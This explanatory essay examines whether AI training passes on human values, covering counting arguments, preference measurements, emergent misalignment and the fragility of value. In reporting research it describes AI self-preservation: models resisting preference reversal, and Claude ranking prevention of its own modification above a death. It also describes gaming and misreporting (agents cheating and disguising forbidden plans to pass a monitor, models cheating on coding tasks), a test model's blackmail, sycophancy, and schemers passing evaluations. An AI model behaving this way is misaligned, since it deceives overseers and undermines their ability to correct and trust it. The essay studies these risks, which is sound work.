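*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) answers counting arguments with a parody. Researchers trained a network to add pairs of numbers of up to four digits, using 992 sums as examples. There are 100 million such pairs and 19,999 possible totals. The number of ways to assign a total to every pair while getting all 992 examples right has more than 430 million digits, and nearly all of them give wrong answers to nearly all the other sums. A counting argument would therefore predict that the network would memorise its examples and fail at everything else, but it learned to add.

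Networks that fail in this way do exist. Belrose and Pope cite an experiment in which researchers rewarded networks for doing badly on examples outside the training set. These networks were near perfect on the training examples and little better than chance on new ones. Ordinary training passed close to many such networks but arrived at one that got 98.5% of new examples right. So training doesn't pick at random from all the networks that fit the training data, and we can't work out how likely each outcome is just by counting the possible networks.

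*Counting Arguments in AI Safety* (2026) argues that "a random goal" means nothing until someone says how training picks goals. It uses a puzzle known as Bertrand's paradox, in which an equilateral triangle sits inside a circle with its corners on the rim, and a random straight line is drawn from rim to rim. The chance that the line is longer than a side of the triangle depends on how the line is chosen. It is one third if the line joins two random points on the rim, one half if the line crosses a radius at right angles at a random point, and one quarter if the line's midpoint is a random point inside the circle.

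Defenders of the counting argument reply that they meant to give simpler goals more weight, not to treat every goal as equally likely. This weighting also explains why the network learned to add, since the rule for addition is much simpler than a list of 100 million arbitrary answers. But the simplest goal that fits the training data may not be the one we want. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that human values involve many exceptions and fine distinctions, so a network may find it simpler to learn a shortcut that gives the right behaviour on most training examples. This could happen even if only one solution fit all the training data perfectly.

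The success of networks at addition gives less reassurance about schemers than about shortcuts, because a network that can't add will fail a test on new sums, while a schemer would pass a test of its conduct if it recognised that it was being tested.

Belrose and Pope doubt that an AI system has a separate goal that could differ from its behaviour in this way. They think it has learned many habits that different situations trigger, and that "goal" is our name for the pattern. They put the chance that scheming will arise spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, which is very confident for an estimate that rests on a disputed account of what goals are. A system made of habits could still have some that serve us well in familiar situations and badly in new ones. The counting argument gives a reason not to assume that training will produce the intended goal, but how likely it is to do so depends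 on what training favours, which has to be determined by experiment.

### Knowing a value and holding it

AI systems might inherit human values because current systems have learned from an enormous record of what people care about. In *More Was Possible*, her review of the book, Clara Collier writes that the most advanced systems learn from text that encodes human values and ways of thinking. She thinks this is a reason to doubt that AI systems would have alien aims.

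Barnett had made a related argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*. It would once have seemed very hard to write a program that judges a described outcome roughly as an ordinary person would. GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, comes fairly close. If you ask it whether you could cure a man's loneliness by sedating him for life, its answer will identify the problem. Barnett claims that developers now have a usable way to judge outcomes, and that they can use it to score another system's conduct in far more cases than people could check. He stresses that he isn't accusing MIRI of having thought that AIs would fail to understand human values.

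However, a good judge in training doesn't guarantee that the system being trained will adopt good values. A system could know a value without holding it, like the professor who wrote superb papers on helping strangers but never felt like helping any. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to know perfectly well what humans value, but they doubt that it would care.

Training also affects knowledge and motives differently. If a system has a false belief about what upsets people, it will make worse predictions, and training will tend to correct the belief. But training won't tend to correct an unintended motive as long as the system's behaviour earns the reward. We should therefore expect more capable systems to know more about human values, but we can't assume that their motives will improve at the same rate.

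Carlsmith accepts the distinction but thinks that knowledge still helps, because if a system has a concept of honesty before anyone rewards it for honest answers, training can attach its motives to that concept instead of building a stranger substitute. Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether human data makes AIs more likely to care about human concepts and answer, "Yes, but this doesn't help much." They compare the task to getting the works of Shakespeare from monkeys with typewriters. Settling for the first act of *Hamlet* and correcting the spelling would improve the chances astronomically, but they would still be hopeless. The comparison relies on the disputed assumption that an AI's values must match ours almost as exactly as a text must match *Hamlet*.

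The account by Marks and colleagues suggests how an AI system's knowledge of people could affect what it does. If the system acts by working out what a certain character would do next, and training has settled on an honest character, then its knowledge of honest people directly shapes its actions. This is probably the best argument that training would pass on human values. But human writing is also full of liars, tyrants and jealous lovers, and training could settle on one of these characters instead.

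Yudkowsky and Soares answer that many different goals could lead an AI to act friendly. Barnett and colleagues reply that the same is true of a colleague who brings home-made cookies to the office. He may be generous, or he may be planning to poison everyone, but without some evidence of a plot we eat the cookies. That is sensible with colleagues, because we know a great deal about people and very few of them are poisoners. We have much less experience with AI systems, though the millions of conversations people have with them each day provide some evidence, and we have no experience with very powerful ones.

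### One reward, three goals

Suppose that a bank trains an AI system to advise its customers, who press a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button after each conversation. Training rewards the thumbs-up. Imagine three systems that might result:

- Helper wants customers' finances to go well.
- Pleaser wants customers to press thumbs-up.
- Thanker wants to receive messages that contain words of thanks.

A woman asks whether to save her bonus or use it to pay off a credit card that charges 24% interest. All three systems tell her to pay off the card, and she presses thumbs-up. After a million conversations like this one, all three have the same score.

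Then a man writes that he is thrilled to be putting his whole pension into his brother-in-law's restaurant. Helper warns him against it, and he presses thumbs-down. Pleaser and Thanker congratulate him. If the training data include many such conversations, Pleaser and Thanker earn more reward than Helper. Yudkowsky and Soares say this happened with real chatbots, which learned to do whatever earns a thumbs-up rather than what is good for the user.

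The systems would behave differently if each controlled the bank, and eventually much more. Helper would manage people's money well, but it might freeze the man's pension for his own good, which he would resent. Pleaser would no longer need to give good advice, because it could hide customers' losses from them or take over the buttons. If it needed real people to press the buttons, it would have a reason to keep people alive but not to keep them free. Thanker wouldn't need people at all, because it could fill its computers with thank-you messages it wrote itself.

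The book tells a similar story about Mink, a chatbot whose makers train it to keep users chatting. As Scott Alexander retells it on his blog Astral Codex Ten, in the simplest version Mink becomes superintelligent, puts humans in cages, and makes them chat all day and express delight. In a version with one small complication, Mink prefers artificial chat partners and kills everybody.

The bank could improve its training by asking customers for a rating a year later, when the restaurant has closed. Flattery would then be rated poorly, but a version of Pleaser that wanted good ratings after a year would still do well. Each new kind of case rules out some goals and leaves others. *Alignment via Generalization* (2026) studies this mathematically, examining how many imperfect stand-ins for the intended objective a learner must see before it does well on those it hasn't seen. Any guarantee depends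 on assumptions about how the seen and unseen stand-ins are connected.

A few training cases are sometimes enough to teach a system the intended goal. A commenter on Belrose and Pope's essay points out that the coin-collecting agent learned to seek the coin once researchers moved it in a couple of percent of the training games. Countless strange rules would also have fitted those games, but the agent learned the intended one. A pessimist would reply that developers cannot include even a few training cases in which the system really does control the world.

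The example also assumes that each system pursues some outcome as far as it can. Carlsmith thinks developers should avoid building systems like that. They could instead aim for one that follows instructions and refuses certain actions, such as tampering with the buttons, whatever those actions would achieve. Its motives could be rather strange without causing a disaster, as long as it kept refusing those actions in the situations it met. He admits that a system with some long-term aim might look for a harmful way to pursue it that its refusals didn't cover.

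### Which observations would favour either side?

Ordinary helpfulness can't show whether training passes on human values, because Helper, Pleaser and Thanker all give the woman with the credit card the same advice. In *Aren't developers regularly making their AIs nice and safe and obedient?*, Yudkowsky and Soares therefore look at unusual cases, including a model that resorted to blackmail in a test, another that regularly cheated on coding tasks, and chatbots that fed users' delusions. They say one would expect such behavior if AIs had alien drives.

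Barnett and colleagues reply that every item on the list is distinctly human, since people blackmail, cheat and flatter. Collier makes the same point about chatbots that flatter their users, since flattery keeps people coming back and makes money for the company. If they are right, these cases support the view that AI systems inherit human values, but those values can be harmful. An AI inclined to blackmail would be just as dangerous if it had inherited that inclination from people.

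Carlsmith complains that people who worry about alignment often count an AI's bad behaviour in unfamiliar situations as evidence for their view, but don't count good behaviour there as evidence against it. He had seen no especially worrying case of an AI going rogue in pursuit of a truly strange long-term goal, though he warned that this could change fast.

A case of that kind would support Yudkowsky and Soares's view, particularly if the goal matched nothing in human writing and the system pursued it at the expense of its assigned task. Their view would also gain support if systems became stranger as developers used more reinforcement learning. Inheritance of human values would look more likely if systems kept telling people unwelcome truths when a lie would earn more approval, when they had no sign that anyone was watching, and in situations unlike their training. Experiments on current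 models can test some of this.

How much we can learn from such tests about far more powerful systems depends partly on how AI develops. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a gap between the AIs that people can safely test and the first one that could kill everybody, so they think any alignment method must work across that gap on the first try. Barnett and colleagues expect AIs to pass through many levels in between, and compare AIs at those levels to Microsoft, which would be hard to shut down but can't take over the world. If AI develops in that way, the bank could find out that it had built Pleaser while Pleaser controlled only a few accounts.

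## What do measurements of current AI systems show about their values?

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) tested what 23 language models prefer by making each choose between two outcomes, thousands of times. The outcomes came from 500 short descriptions of ways the world might be, such as the model receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. For each pair, the model had to answer "A" or "B". The researchers asked each question in both orders, so that a habit of choosing the first option would cancel out.

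They then looked for a utility function, which gives every outcome a number so that the model tends to choose the outcome with the higher one. Models don't always answer the same question the same way, so each outcome gets an average utility, μ, and a variance, σ², which measures how much the utility wobbles. The chance that a model picks x over y is then

P(x over y) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

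where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If x has an average utility of 1, y has 0 and both variances are 1, the model should pick x about 76% of the time. When one set of numbers predicts nearly all of a model's choices, including choices the researchers held back, its preferences are coherent.

Larger models had more coherent preferences. Preferences contradict each other if they form a loop, such as preferring a parrot to a bicycle, a bicycle to a piano, and a piano to a parrot. In the largest models, fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three options formed a loop. The larger models' preferences were also more similar to one another, and Mazeika and colleagues suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text.

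Some of the preferences would appal most people. GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own well-being above that of a middle-class American. More reassuringly, larger models tended strongly to reject outcomes in which an AI gained power by force. But they were also less willing to accept futures in which their preferences had reversed. Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that today's models actively resist retraining.

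The ten-to-one figure comes from fitted curves, not from any single answer. For each country, the researchers fitted U(N) = a ln(N) + b, where N is the number of lives. If two countries have the same a, the exchange rate between them is e^(d/a), where d is the difference between their b values. A rate of ten to one requires d = 2.3 when a = 1, but only d = 0.23 when a = 0.1, a value at which the model hardly distinguishes ten lives from a hundred. A slight preference between countries can therefore produce an extreme exchange rate. The bigger weakness is that the models only answered questions, and their answers had no consequences for anyone.

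### The same choice in a different setting

People ask models for essays and news articles far more often than they ask them to choose between two states of the world. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues, 2026) therefore puts these choices inside writing tasks. Five models, from the small Llama-3.1-8B to Claude Sonnet 4.6, chose between the outcomes in every pair drawn from a set of 50. They did so while working on a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script, and also with no task.

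Models ranked outcomes in broadly the same order across settings. The average correlation between a model's rankings in two settings was 0.96, where 1 means identical. Whatever they were writing, models ranked saving lives above receiving money, and receiving money above debt. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank between at least two settings. For a typical pair of outcomes, the highest exchange rate across the settings was 2.47 times the lowest. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, it ranked preventing a modification of the AI above preventing one death, and this held for deaths in six of seven world regions. The same was true for two regions when it was writing a vlog script, and for none in the other settings.

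Ordinary randomness can't explain this. In a related test, Trhlik and colleagues asked Llama-3.3-70B questions such as which of two countries had better vibes or was more democratic. Changing the setting made a statistically significant difference in 37% of comparisons, against 10% for rewording the question and 5% for changing the amount of randomness in the model's answers.

We can't tell from the experiment whether a model's preferences changed or only its guess about what the user wanted. A ghostwriter may express one set of opinions for a bishop and another for a football manager without changing his own. But if a model works the same way, its answers when no task is set also reflect a guess about what the user wants, and we have no special reason to treat them as its real views.

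*Incoherent Values?* (Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar, 2026) used a different test. A model that prefers a drug that cures half of patients to a new national park should still prefer the drug if it cures nine in ten. The researchers took 100 of Mazeika and colleagues' outcomes and had an AI model write three worse and three better versions of each. The model being tested then chose between each of the seven versions and 30 unrelated statements. A series of seven passed if the tested model never chose a better version less often than a worse one.

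The smallest version of GPT-5.4 passed 25.3% of the time, the middle one 54.1% and the largest 41.3%. When the models could reason before answering, the figures rose to 58.2%, 74.3% and 58.6%. Coherence therefore depended more on reasoning than on size, which doesn't fit the earlier finding that larger models are more coherent. The test is strict, because one small dip fails a whole series. It also relies on another AI model's judgement that each version in a series was better than the last, though human reviewers checked the series too.

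Most of this research assumes that a model has one ranking and that its inconsistencies are random noise. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) tests that assumption and finds that the inconsistencies have a pattern. They remain when the wording and order of the options stay fixed, and several rankings predict the choices better than one. A model may therefore have several rankings, with different ones determining its choices at different times. That would fit Belrose and Pope's view of an AI system as a collection of habits, and it makes the question of what a model values harder to answer than the first study suggested.

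### Will a model work for what it prefers?

We doubt that people care much about something if they won't make even a small effort to get it. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether seven models act on the preferences they state. They first repeated the forced choices and found them very coherent, since a utility function predicted an average of 94.4% of the held-out choices. They then asked the same models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals and reports on technical failures, and to translate from Chinese.

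Each task was supposedly part of a competition in which a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the model's entry won. The model had ranked that outcome highly in one version of the task and low in the other. Three AI judges compared the two pieces of work without knowing which was which. Excluding ties, the work for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, which is indistinguishable from chance.

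The judges could detect extra effort. When the prompt simply urged the model to do well, its work won 76.8% of the time against work done without the urging. Zhou and Ackerman also tested harmful causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid. Even after they removed outright refusals, work for these causes won only 40.5% of the time against work for no cause.

A model, like a person in the same position, might not believe in the sponsor, but the harmful causes were just as imaginary and still affected the work. Some dispositions that training deliberately instils seem to influence what models do, while many of the preferences found through forced choices may not. The alarming exchange rates are therefore weak evidence that GPT-4o would sacrifice Americans if it could, and a model's kind answers are likewise weak evidence that it would make any effort to be kind.

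Other tests find preferences that do affect models' behavior. In free-form questions, such as which painting to rescue from a burning museum, Mazeika and colleagues' largest models named the option with the highest utility more than 60% of the time, though this test also measured only what the models said. *AI Revealed Preferences* (2026) required 20 models to carry out the tasks they picked. All 20 had similar preferences, and they chose the short version of a task more often when it was tedious than when it was creative. People also dislike tedious work, but this similarity is weak evidence about what a system would do if it controlled the world.

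In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models seemed more concerned for others and for the environment when asked about their preferences than when playing strategic games, where they favoured their own payoff more than their answers would suggest. Some of the difference may come from poor planning rather than selfishness. *Mind the Gap* (2026) reports that the gap between what models say and what they choose depends on how researchers ask, so no single figure describes it.

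### One bad habit can spread

Researchers can also change one part of a model's behaviour and see what else changes. In 2025 Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, which means they trained the finished model further on a small set of examples. Each of the 6,000 examples was a request for computer code with an answer that contained a security hole. GPT-4o learned to write insecure code, but it also began giving malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming. Betley and colleagues called this effect emergent misalignment, and *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) describes and extends their discovery.

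Betley and colleagues then presented the same faulty code as material for a course on computer security. Most of the broad misbehaviour disappeared, according to *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), so the code alone wasn't responsible. The misbehaviour seems to have depended on what the examples implied about whoever wrote them. A teacher may have a good reason to show students a security hole, but a programmer has no good reason to slip one into a customer's software.

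Wang and colleagues at OpenAI found the same effect after training models on bad advice about health, law, money, car maintenance and several other subjects. They tested the models on 44 questions. One model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested that someone who needed cash quickly rob a bank, then start a Ponzi scheme. Training on subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than training on absurd advice.

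Reinforcement learning could also produce the effect, without examples of bad answers to copy. Wang and colleagues suggest that the models already had some internal representation of bad characters, which the training drew on. One model's written reasoning referred to a "bad boy" persona.

They looked for such a representation using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that separates a network's internal activity into many distinct patterns. One pattern corresponded to what they call a toxic persona. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o malicious, and weakening it made the retrained models behave better. In the persona subspace study, removing a small set of such patterns from a model's activity during fine-tuning cut broad misbehaviour from 27.7% to zero. Adding them to a model that had received no bad training raised misbehaviour to as much as 45.4%.

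Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activated similar patterns, and found stories about villains and domination. Training models directly on those documents did not reliably make them behave badly, but training them on the same material rewritten as questions and answers did. Training a model on stories about villains therefore seems less risky than training it to give a villain's answers itself.

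These results support Marks and colleagues' view that training brings out one character among many. In human writing, people who secretly sabotage their customers also tend to lie and cheat, so a model may learn these traits together. If good traits are also learned together, developers who reward honesty in ordinary cases might get decency in cases they never thought of. Wang and colleagues found that about 200 harmless examples were enough to undo the misalignment caused by insecure code. This is encouraging, although the model had behaved well before the bad training, so the examples restored a good character rather than creating one.

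The same mechanism is dangerous because a training mistake that rewards one bad habit might also give the model a bad character overall. However, most of these experiments used examples that researchers had deliberately made bad, and measured what models wrote in reply to odd questions. Wang and colleagues studied models that cheated on real coding tasks and found more deception and more sabotage of oversight, but no general pattern of malicious behavior.

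Training on bad examples does not always change a model's behavior and its self-description together. Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026), in *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, fine-tuned one model, Qwen 2.5 32B, on six kinds of bad example. Some versions behaved badly and described themselves as misaligned. Others produced harmful answers but described themselves as aligned, so asking them about their values would not have revealed the problem. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) proposes that such training also damages a model's ability to keep its characters distinct. If so, the model has become less able to maintain its intended character, which would be harder to correct than a switch from one character to another.

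### Values in ordinary conversations

Laboratory questions are often stranger than what most people ask chatbots. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) studied what Anthropic's model Claude does in ordinary use. They took 700,000 conversations from one week in February 2025, mostly with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and kept the 308,210 that called for some judgement rather than just facts. Claude then labelled the values in its own replies. For instance, if a user complained about her job and Claude suggested that she ask to reshape her role, the label might be "personal agency".

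Claude expressed 3,307 different values in the conversations studied, but a few were much more common than others. Helpfulness appeared in 23.4% of the conversations, professionalism in 22.9% and transparency in 17.4%. The rest varied with the subject. For example, "healthy boundaries" came up in relationship advice and "historical accuracy" in discussions of controversial events. Claude usually supported users' values. It strongly resisted them in 3.0% of conversations, mostly when users wanted something that probably broke Anthropic's rules. Claude rarely expressed plainly undesirable values, and the cases where it did helped Anthropic find users who had bypassed the safeguards.

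Most people would accept nearly all of these values in an assistant. Human reviewers agreed with Claude's labels 98.8% of the time, which eases the worry about a model grading its own work. But the labels describe Claude's replies rather than its motives. Pleaser, the imaginary bank adviser that wanted only a thumbs-up, would also be helpful, professional and clear. The cases where Claude resisted a user are more informative, because refusing a customer usually lowers approval. Even these leave some doubt, since Anthropic trains Claude to refuse such requests, and we can't tell from a refusal how broadly the disposition behind it applies.

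### What developers report, and what they can repair

Newer models do more of their work as agents, with little supervision. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 reports no new concerning alignment properties. It compares Opus 5 with the more capable Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, the blogger thezvi quotes Anthropic's view that the risk from a slightly older model was very low, but higher than for models before Claude Mythos Preview. He thinks that alignment techniques are improving, but that capabilities are improving faster. A more capable model can therefore behave better than its predecessor and still be more dangerous.

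OpenAI says in its safety overview that GPT-6 Astra is better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol, particularly at respecting security boundaries and staying within its authorised scope. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, however, the model's written reasoning is harder to monitor. Agents still sometimes breach their instructions, and their written reasoning is one of the few places where people can look for an explanation. These are also companies' assessments of their own products. They are useful because the companies have the best access to the models, but people would normally want an independent assessment too.

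If developers can find a fault, they may be able to remove it with little training. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents try to fix ten known faults, including flattery, deception, power seeking and following instructions hidden in a document. Teams of five agents, all running Claude Opus 4.8, proposed training methods for small open models with roughly two to seven billion weights. Each method had about half an hour of training on one chip, and a team could try new methods for up to 48 hours.

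Each method's score was the geometric mean of its improvements on three to five tests of the same fault. Unlike an ordinary average, this gives zero to a method that makes no improvement on one of the tests, however well it does on the others. For all ten faults, the top method also improved results on a test the agents had never seen. The methods the researchers then selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger. When agents trained against only one test, the improvement didn't carry over to others. The faults became less common but did not disappear. In two comparisons on flattery, the complete system closed 23.3% and 29.4% of the gap to a perfect score.

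Chen and colleagues also collected ideas from 28 experienced safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On all seven faults for which people offered ideas, the agents' best method beat the best human one, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans could not test and revise their ideas and the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

In a more ambitious trial, Claude Sonnet 5 prepared training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. Training on about 2,400 examples raised the early version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released after full alignment training. This suggests that a model may not need much data to learn to behave well on known tests, though the early version had already had some alignment training. Chen and colleagues did not test whether the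 improvements would last through extended reinforcement learning on other tasks.

The agents themselves sometimes cheated, in 39 of the 1,601 methods they proposed (2.4%). In most cases the agent resubmitted the same method, hoping to score higher by chance, but some agents disguised a forbidden plan to get it past the reviewer. The monitor that caught them was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it might have missed any trick that the agents didn't recognise as cheating. Chen and colleagues warn that an agent trying harder to evade detection could tamper with the scoring, and that their approach can't fix faults that nobody has written a test for.

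### From good conduct now to good conduct with power

The philosopher Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, thinks current models give us some reason to doubt the worst predictions about AI. He says he would like more money but wouldn't rob a bank, because he also cares about other people and the law. An AI system with slightly wrong goals might likewise have too many other concerns to want to disempower humanity. He asked GPT-4o what it would do if its only aim were to cure cancer as quickly as possible, and whether it would consider giving everyone tumours to speed up the research. GPT-4o refused and gave sensible moral reasons.

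Zhou and Ackerman's results give us reason to discount evidence such as a refusal in conversation. Thorstad makes a better argument when he observes that no known case of an AI system learning the wrong goal is close to extreme enough to lead it to take over, and that many of the known cases involve very simple systems. The measurements above mostly support him. They revealed biases, flattery, cheating and some nasty characters that researchers had deliberately drawn out, but no model that pursued one strange goal at the expense of everything else.

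These measurements don't show what happens when a system with loosely held preferences becomes more capable. Reasoning made GPT-5.4's preferences more coherent, so a system that reasoned for much longer might settle on one of its several rankings. If it did, we could not reliably predict which one from its average answers today.

How much we learn from a test depends on how differently good and bad systems would behave in it. Suppose that a decent system gives honest advice in 99 out of 100 ordinary conversations, and one that seeks only approval does so in 95. A single honest answer then multiplies the odds that the system is decent by 99/95, or only about 1.04. If honesty would annoy the user, the figures might be 90 and 10 out of 100, and one honest answer would multiply the odds by nine. But a system that behaved well only because it recognised a test would pass both kinds of test, and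 we would learn nothing from its good results. The most useful tests therefore measure whether a system behaves well under temptation, provided that the temptation looks real.

Tests can also miss rare failures. If a system passes 10,000 independent tests without failing, we can be about 95% confident that it fails less than three times in 10,000. So a system that made a million decisions a day could still fail up to 300 times a day. People can tolerate this in an assistant, because they can usually correct its mistakes, but they might not survive one such failure in a system that controlled an army. The calculation also applies only if the tests resemble the situations in which the system will act.

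No current test gives a model lasting control over its testers, so none directly measures how a model would behave with that control. If a bank clerk has handled petty cash honestly for years, his employer has some reason to make him treasurer, but the employer also knows a good deal about how people respond to promotion and will keep auditing the accounts. We know much less about how AI systems would respond to gaining power, and a powerful enough system could stop people from checking its conduct. Some of current models' good conduct may depend on developers noticing bad conduct and training it away.

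Even if AI systems gain power gradually, as Barnett and colleagues expect, people would have to rely on evidence from systems they could switch off when they took the final step to one they couldn't.

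## How much would be lost if AI values differed from ours?

The fragility of value is the claim that a future optimised for values slightly different from ours would lose nearly everything we care about. On this view, if training gave a powerful AI system all but one of our values, and nobody could correct the system afterwards, the future would lose nearly all its value rather than a small part of it. *Complexity of value*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, compares this to dialling a phone number, where getting nine of the ten digits right doesn't connect you to someone who is 90% similar to your friend.

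Yudkowsky gives three examples in *Value is Fragile*. Each is a mind with almost all human values and enough power to shape the universe:

- One doesn't mind repetition, so it finds the single best experience and replays it until the end of time.
- Another wants the feelings that humans enjoy but doesn't care whether they match anything real. It feels as though it has found the perfect lover or helped a friend, and does neither.
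- Another cares about everything except conscious experience. It makes real discoveries, but nobody is there to enjoy them.

Yudkowsky isn't sure that the mind without experience is possible, because consciousness still confuses him. He also accepts that some omissions would do less damage than these. But he thinks there is more than one value whose omission alone would make the future worthless, and that the loss would be permanent, because no one would be left who wanted the missing value back.

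Yudkowsky thinks an intelligent mind needn't get bored, and he bases this on a standard problem in AI, the trade-off between exploring and exploiting. A man who moves to a new town and wants only good dinners will try different restaurants for a while. Once he is unlikely to find a better one, he should stop looking and go back every night for the best dish he has found. Most people would tire of it, because evolution gave humans a liking for novelty for its own sake. Yudkowsky expects most powerful optimisers to explore only as long as exploring is useful, and then to repeat the best thing they have found.

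### Why similar aims come apart

People with quite different values often agree about what to do. In *An Even Deeper Atheism*, Carlsmith quotes Scott Alexander, who observes that utilitarians, religious believers and people who base morality on rules all approve of giving to charity and disapprove of stealing from the poor. But Alexander suggests that if each group pursued its principles as far as possible, the utilitarians would fill the universe with rats on heroin, and the believers would spend all their time singing hymns inside giant cubes of semiprecious stone. He compares their moral systems to train lines that share a track through the city before going to different towns.

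Carlsmith explains how a small error in an AI's values might lead to a nearly worthless future. He compares two ways of scoring possible futures, one right and the other slightly wrong. Among the options people normally consider, those that do well on one score also do well on the other. A powerful optimiser searches through vastly more options and picks the one that the wrong method scores highest. At that extreme, the two scores may no longer be related. If so, the chosen option will on average be no better, by the right score, than a random arrangement of matter, which is worth very little.

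Writers on AI call this extremal Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. For example, a school under mild pressure to raise its exam results may improve its teaching. Under heavy pressure it may drill pupils on old papers, and under extreme pressure it may change their answers. Carlsmith warns that the argument isn't conclusive, because someone still has to explain when and why the two scores diverge.

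The philosopher Neth, in *Against Proxy Optimization*, gives a partial answer for one kind of wrong score, using a model that the AI researchers Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell introduced in 2020. In this model, the world is a list of quantities, such as happiness and beauty, each with a lowest possible level. Resources are limited, so at some point more of one quantity means less of another. The optimiser's score counts only some of the quantities and rises whenever one of those rises. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell proved that if the optimiser reaches the highest possible score, every quantity the score leaves out will be at its lowest level. If one were any higher, the optimiser could still raise its score by moving resources from that quantity to one the score counts.

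An AI that optimises for only part of what people value doesn't always make them worse off. In one of Neth's examples, true value is happiness (x) plus beauty (y), and the world can produce any combination for which 2ˣ + 2ʸ is no more than 20. The best combination is about 3.32 of each, for a total of 6.64. An optimiser that counts only happiness will produce about 4.25 of happiness and no beauty. That is a loss if the world started with 3 of each, for a total of 6, but a gain if it started with 2 of each, for a total of 4.

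Neth argues that if we already have a reasonable balance of goods and couldn't make up for losing one of them, optimising for only part of what we value will eventually make things worse than they are now. He doesn't say how quickly this would happen. One remedy he considers is to stop when things start getting worse. That would work for an exam policy, but it would work for an AI system only if the system let people switch it off.

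### A hundred units and ten goods

How much we lose also depends on how the things we value fit together. Imagine that an AI system has 100 units of resources to divide among ten goods that humans care about, such as health, friendship, freedom, knowledge and beauty. Let x₁ be the amount it spends on the first good, x₂ the amount it spends on the second, and so on. Here are two possible ways to calculate the total value:

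Sum of square roots: V = √x₁ + √x₂ + … + √x₁₀

Product: V = x₁ × x₂ × … × x₁₀

With the square roots, each extra unit of a good adds less value than the one before, but each good still adds value independently of the others. With the product, each good multiplies the value of the others. Both totals are highest when the AI spends ten units on each good.

| How the AI spends 100 units | Sum of square roots | Product, as a share of the best |
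|---|---|---|
| Ten on each good | 31.6 | 100% |
| Five on one good, the rest shared equally | 31.5 | 81% |
| One on one good, the rest shared equally | 30.8 | 24% |
| Nothing on one good, the rest shared equally | 30.0 | 0% |
| Everything on one good | 10.0 | 0% |
| Everything on paperclips | 0 | 0% |

An AI might ignore one of ten goods and divide resources equally among the other nine. We would lose 5% of the possible value if total value is the sum of the square roots of the amounts of each good, and all of it if total value is the product of the amounts. The AI behaves the same way in both cases, so to settle the dispute over fragility we have to know how human values combine different goods, as well as study AI systems.

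The paperclip maximiser scores zero either way, because it spends nothing on any of the ten goods. People who expect AI systems to have completely arbitrary aims therefore don't need to assume that value is fragile. Fragility matters if AI systems have values close to ours. Even with the product, a small enough error does limited damage, since halving the spending on one good loses only 19% of the value.

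To find out which shape fits our values, we need to know what it means for one future to be half as good as another. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) defines a future as half as good as the best one if it is exactly as good as a coin toss between the best one and human extinction. Suppose you could be certain of a future with nine of the goods and no beauty. If your values fit the sum of square roots, you would refuse to swap it for a gamble with a 90% chance of the best future and a 10% chance of extinction. If they fit the product, you would accept the gamble even if the chance of extinction were 99%, because you would think a future without beauty no better than extinction.

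Few people would accept that gamble for beauty. It is more tempting if the missing good is consciousness, since many people think a universe that nobody experiences has no value. Human values may therefore include a few goods that the value of everything else depends on, and many others that add some value of their own.

Moorhouse and MacAskill think the product is often closer to the truth. They point out that someone whose life is going very well apart from chronic pain or severe depression may be much closer in overall well-being to a typical person than to the people with the best lives. They describe a toy model in which the value of the future is the product of several independent factors, each equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. With five factors, each factor averages 0.5, but the value of the future averages only about 0.03. Even a future better than three quarters of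 the others is worth just 0.034.

These low figures follow from the decision to multiply, so they aren't evidence that multiplying is right. The example of depression gives only limited support, because a typical person's life is still worth a good deal, whereas multiplying leaves no value at all when one good is missing. Moorhouse and MacAskill admit that their conclusion isn't intuitively obvious. It implies that we should give up the certainty of any one of many wonderful-seeming futures for a 60% chance of a near-best future and a 40% chance of extinction.

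People also disagree about whether Yudkowsky's examples are so bad. Carlsmith says that some of his friends would be happy with a future of endlessly repeated bliss, or wonderful experiences disconnected from reality. If they would still think so on reflection, the absence of boredom wouldn't destroy value as they see it.

### Missing pieces and small errors

In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) doubts that real AI systems would leave out a whole value. She compares values to faces. A face without a nose looks badly wrong, but that doesn't make faces fragile in any worrying sense. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but AI systems that learn from photographs almost never do. Grace says that forgetting a value such as boredom is a mistake a person would make when writing down human values from memory, which probably seemed closer to the plan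 in 2009.

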